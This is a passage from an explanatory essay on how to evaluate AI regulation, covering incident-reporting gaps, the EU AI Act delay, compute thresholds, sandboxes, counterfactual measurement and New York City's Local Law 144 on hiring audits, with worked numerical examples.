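- Gradual changes such as a loss of trust or skills, which no company could report as an incident.
- Harm from systems that are neither high-risk nor at the frontier, which includes most of the AI in use.
- Harm that the developer never learns about, for example because someone downloaded the model and ran it privately.

The laws help most with disclosure, which is only one of the six filters a harm must pass through before it appears in a public database. A company can't report a harm that nobody has noticed or connected to its system.

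None of the laws requires companies to report how much their systems are used, so a regulator can't calculate harm rates from the reports and may investigate the wrong developer first. Developers already count users' conversations with their systems, so adding that number to each report would take almost no extra work.

None of these laws requires companies to report benefits either. Most companies would happily do so, so a useful requirement would have to specify in advance how benefits are measured. For example, a law could require a company that sells an AI medical assistant to public hospitals to publish the results of every trial it runs, including those in which patients did no better.

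The reports that do arrive may be hard to compare. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither Article 72 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how companies should analyse the data they collect. A draft of the code called for a "root cause analysis" of each incident, but Ezell and colleagues found that the EU had not explained how to do one or what information to use. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission issued a reporting form for general-purpose models in November 2025 but has not yet published its final guidance on incidents under Article 73.

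### The European postponement

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed them by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, and the regulation postpones the rules that define those systems, though it does not postpone the two articles by name.

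The delay will last longer for many products. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

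The EU's stated reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Companies would have had to meet requirements that nobody had yet spelled out in detail, and the EU judged the cost of doing so too high to keep the date.

The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment. It explained that the amendments were "technical in nature", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment when a proposal will have a major impact or when there are several options. Both conditions seem to apply to a 16-month delay, since the Commission could have chosen a shorter one or postponed only some of the duties. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* makes a similar complaint about the wider package of digital reforms. The European Ombudsman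 has also found maladministration in how the Commission prepared some earlier "urgent" proposals, though these were not about AI.

The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, or about 15 to 45 cents for each person in the EU. The delay may well have been sensible, but to judge it, a government would also need to know how much harm the duties would have prevented in that time and what people gain from products that reach them sooner. Without standards, the duties would probably have prevented less harm than lawmakers hoped.

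Companies can often estimate the cost of complying with a rule before it takes effect, but nobody can observe how much harm it prevents until afterwards. A government that revises a rule before it applies will therefore hear mostly about costs.

Some of the changes also affect how much the EU will learn. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. The final law keeps a simplified form of registration, so outsiders can still see which companies have made that judgment. But it drops the plan for a compulsory template for monitoring systems after sale. Companies will instead get guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027, which gives them more flexibility but makes their results harder to combine.

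### Rules that allow for ignorance

Legislators can also write rules that adjust to what people learn. But each of the common designs needs its own information and can fail badly without it.

**Triggered commitments.** An if-then commitment needs a test that reliably detects the dangerous ability and a threshold that corresponds to real danger. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still lists both as research problems. Its priorities include studies of how much AI helps would-be attackers, practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and tests that work even when a model can tell it is being tested.

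The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows how a trigger can fail even if the model performs at its full ability. Suppose a law had required extra safeguards once AI doubled a novice's chance of success. The trial neither showed a doubling nor ruled one out. Such a law should therefore specify what happens after an inconclusive result, for instance by requiring temporary safeguards until someone has run a larger trial.

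**Compute thresholds.** Regulators use the number of calculations in training as a stand-in for risk because a developer knows it in advance and a model's behavior cannot hide it. To set a good threshold, regulators need to know how computing power relates to danger, and that relationship keeps changing.

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of chip time for the main training of its V3 model. If each chip averaged about 350 trillion calculations a second, the total was:

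2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.5 × 10¹⁴ = about 3.5 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the EU's threshold and less than a twentieth of California's. With some further training, DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025. R1 is weak by current standards, but it shows that a leading model can fall below both thresholds.

The problem grows as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations now would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below both thresholds. Lowering the thresholds to keep up would cover more and more harmless models. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers to question first, but it is a poor test of whether a model is safe. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend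 updates to its definitions every year, which will help only if the agency can find out what smaller models do.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Every EU country must have access to at least one by August 2027, and the AI Office may open another for the whole EU.

A sandbox is useful if somebody compares what happens to the people involved with what happens to similar people who didn't use the system. Otherwise the regulator learns only that a carefully supervised company had no obvious problems. Companies that volunteer may also be more careful than the rest. Under the AI Act, the final report on a company's trial becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so other countries may learn little from it.

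Even a well-run sandbox is too small to detect rare harms. If none of *n* people comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence). A trial of 3,000 people with no serious harm therefore rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If 10 million people then used the system, as many as 10,000 could be seriously harmed without contradicting the trial.

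**Review and expiry dates.** A legislature can require a review of a rule by a certain date, or let the rule lapse unless legislators renew it. The EU requires reviews of its AI Act. In May 2026 the Commission published its first regular review of which uses the Act should ban or treat as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A full evaluation of the Act is due by August 2029. By then some of the duties for high-risk uses will have applied for 20 months and the others for 12, which leaves little time to measure their effects.

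A review needs data from before the rule began as well as after. Without them, the outcome depends on whether the rule expires or renews by default. If it expires, a company that dislikes the rule gains from keeping evidence scarce, because the rule will lapse unless someone can show that it works. If it renews, a regulator that wants to keep its powers has the same incentive. So a legislature that sets an expiry date should also decide who will collect the evidence, and pay them to start before the rule takes effect.

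### Measuring what a rule changed

Judging a law also requires the counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence of how well risk management works in practice, partly because few people have been able to make that comparison.

Suppose a state requires chatbot companies to add safeguards, and researchers count harmful answers per million conversations there and in similar states without the rule. All the figures in this example are invented.

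| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State with the rule | 40 | 24 | −16 |
| Similar states without it | 42 | 32 | −10 |
| Estimated effect of the rule | | | −6 |

Harmful answers in the first state fell by 16 per million conversations, but the rule probably accounts for only 6 of those, because chatbots improved elsewhere too. Someone who looked only at the first state would credit the rule with all 16. With 100 million conversations a year, a fall of 6 per million means 600 fewer harmful answers.

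The rule's safeguards may also block some harmless requests. Suppose that, as a result, people in the state have 10 million fewer useful conversations a year. If each is worth 20 cents to the user, the loss is $2 million a year. Ignoring other costs, the rule is worth having if avoiding a harmful answer is worth more than about $3,300 ($2 million ÷ 600 harmful answers avoided). A government that didn't measure the lost conversations would overlook this loss.

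The hardest part of evaluating a law about frontier models is finding a comparison group. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If California's law leads it to make the model safer, people in Texas benefit too, so a comparison of the two states would show no effect even if the law worked. Comparing companies just above and just below a revenue threshold would avoid this problem, but there are too few frontier developers to learn much that way.

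The EU's exemption for older systems will also free them from the duty to report serious incidents, so there may be no record of how often they fail. Without that record, researchers could not use them as a comparison group for newer systems that must comply.

Regulators could create a comparison group themselves. Few have enough staff to inspect every company at once, so they could choose at random which to inspect first. If the companies inspected early then had fewer failures than those still waiting, the inspections would be the most likely explanation. Someone would have to measure failures the same way in both groups, and not rely on what the inspectors find.

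### Why success can look like failure

A rule that requires companies to report incidents will usually increase the number of reports, even if it makes people safer. Suppose there are 100 serious incidents a year and companies disclose 10% of them. A new law raises that share to 60% and leads companies to prevent 30 of the incidents. Reports rise from 10 to 42, even though incidents fall by 30%.

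Regulators can look for signs that better reporting explains an increase in reports. If the additional reports are mostly about minor incidents, or about events that happened before the law took effect, companies are probably disclosing more. Independent measures, such as death certificates and hospital records, are better still because they don't depend on whether an AI company chose to report. Mengesha and colleagues recommend following trends instead of totals, because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. But a new reporting law changes that bias, so the method is least reliable when the law takes effect.

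Prevented harm leaves no record. If a developer finds a flaw, fixes it and releases the model, nobody can identify the people the flaw would have hurt.

This matters most for rules against rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, and a rule would halve it if it worked. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90.4% if the rule doesn't work (0.99¹⁰) and 95.1% if it does (0.995¹⁰). After ten such years, someone who had thought it 50% likely that the rule worked should raise that probability only to about 51%, which is 0.951 ÷ (0.951 + 0.904). A decade without a catastrophe therefore doesn't prove that the rule worked or that it was unnecessary.

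A government has to judge a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe by events that happen more often. It can check whether safeguards withstand independent attempts to break them, how quickly developers notice failures, and how many near misses occur. These measures don't give the probability of a catastrophe, but a rule that changes none of them is unlikely to be preventing one.

### New York City's law on hiring software

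New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the best-studied attempts to make companies produce evidence about an AI system's effects. Since July 2023 it has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool.

Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. Auditors calculate it by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

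In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that has no tool from one that is hiding a discriminatory tool. The researchers called this "null compliance".

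*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined the city's enforcement of the law. The city agency responsible had received only two complaints about hiring tools. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's helpline never reached the agency.

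The two complaints are almost no evidence of how many employers broke the law. An applicant who receives no notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected her, so the worst violations are the least likely to lead to a complaint.

These studies show that compliance was hard to observe and that enforcement was weak. They provide little evidence of how much discrimination occurred, even at the employers that published their audits, because employers with good results have more reason to publish. Suppose 100 employers each use one such tool, and 20 of the tools have impact ratios below 0.8. If a fifth of the other 80 employers publish their audits and none of these 20 do, the public sees 16 audits, all with ratios of at least 0.8.

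An impact ratio also doesn't compare the software with what it replaced. A ratio of 0.75 for women would be an improvement if human recruiters had previously produced 0.6, but a decline if they had produced 0.9. If the law led an employer to go back to human recruiters, discrimination might have risen or fallen, and no audit would record the change. Differences in who applied can affect the ratio too.

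Researchers often measure discrimination by sending employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. If they had done this in New York and a comparable city before July 2023 and again afterwards, they could have directly estimated the law's effect on discrimination. The city did not require anyone to collect the earlier data, and nobody can collect it now.

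### Scoring the text of a law

Because results are hard to measure, several research groups have tried to evaluate AI policies from their wording. This is much quicker, since the documents are public and a language model can read hundreds of them.

Prabhakar and colleagues score the policies of seven countries and the EU on whether they cover serious risks, protect the people affected and give institutions what they need to carry out their commitments. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly a text emphasises each of five aims, including safety, civil rights and industrial policy. Both groups say that they do not measure whether the policies work.

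Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, compared 684 federal documents with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each part of the economy is to AI risks. The ratings come from the same survey of 272 experts that produced the estimates of catastrophic risk. For each risk, the researchers convert a sector's vulnerability to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. If experts rate health care at 4 out of 5 and 30% of the documents mention it, the gap is:

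(4 − 1) ÷ 4 − 0.30 = 0.45

Hung and colleagues found that finance and health care received little attention relative to how vulnerable experts think they are, while public administration and national security received a lot. This usefully suggests where rules may be missing. But the collection includes proposals that never became law, and it mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. The gap would therefore still be 0.45 if an existing law on medical devices already dealt with most of the danger, and it would shrink if Congress published another hundred proposals that mentioned hospitals and passed none of them. They warn that a large gap does not prove weak oversight and that extensive coverage does not guarantee good governance.

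Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, come closer to results by simulating what policies would do. They start with short stories, written by GPT-4, about harm from AI in the United States about five years from now. A language model rewrites each story as though certain measures were in force, such as a duty on news publishers to disclose their use of AI. Another model, adjusted to imitate the ratings of ordinary people, scores how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, before and after. The researchers then combine three things:

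score = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

The weights α, β and γ reflect how much a policymaker cares about each. The researchers estimated the costs themselves and used ordinary people's ratings of the measures to gauge public support. Political manipulation alone has 31 possible measures, which can be combined in 2³¹ (about 2 billion) ways. The researchers searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best ones and mixes them to produce new ones. With equal weights, the algorithm selected a few cheap and popular measures. With more weight on reducing harm, it selected many more.

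The "reduction in harm" here is the difference between two stories, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that it represents perceived harm, not actual harm. If the language model and the public both believe that labels on AI-generated news prevent manipulation, the simulation will show that labels work even if they don't. The researchers recommend using the method to choose which policies deserve a more expensive evaluation, such as a randomised trial, which is sensible as long as someone then funds the evaluation.

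Local Law 144 would probably have done well under any of these methods. It is binding and specific, requires independent audits and their publication, and carries fines. A story about New York under the law would presumably have included employers publishing their audits, and someone who read only the law's text would have had little reason to predict that students would find only 18 audit reports from 391 employers.
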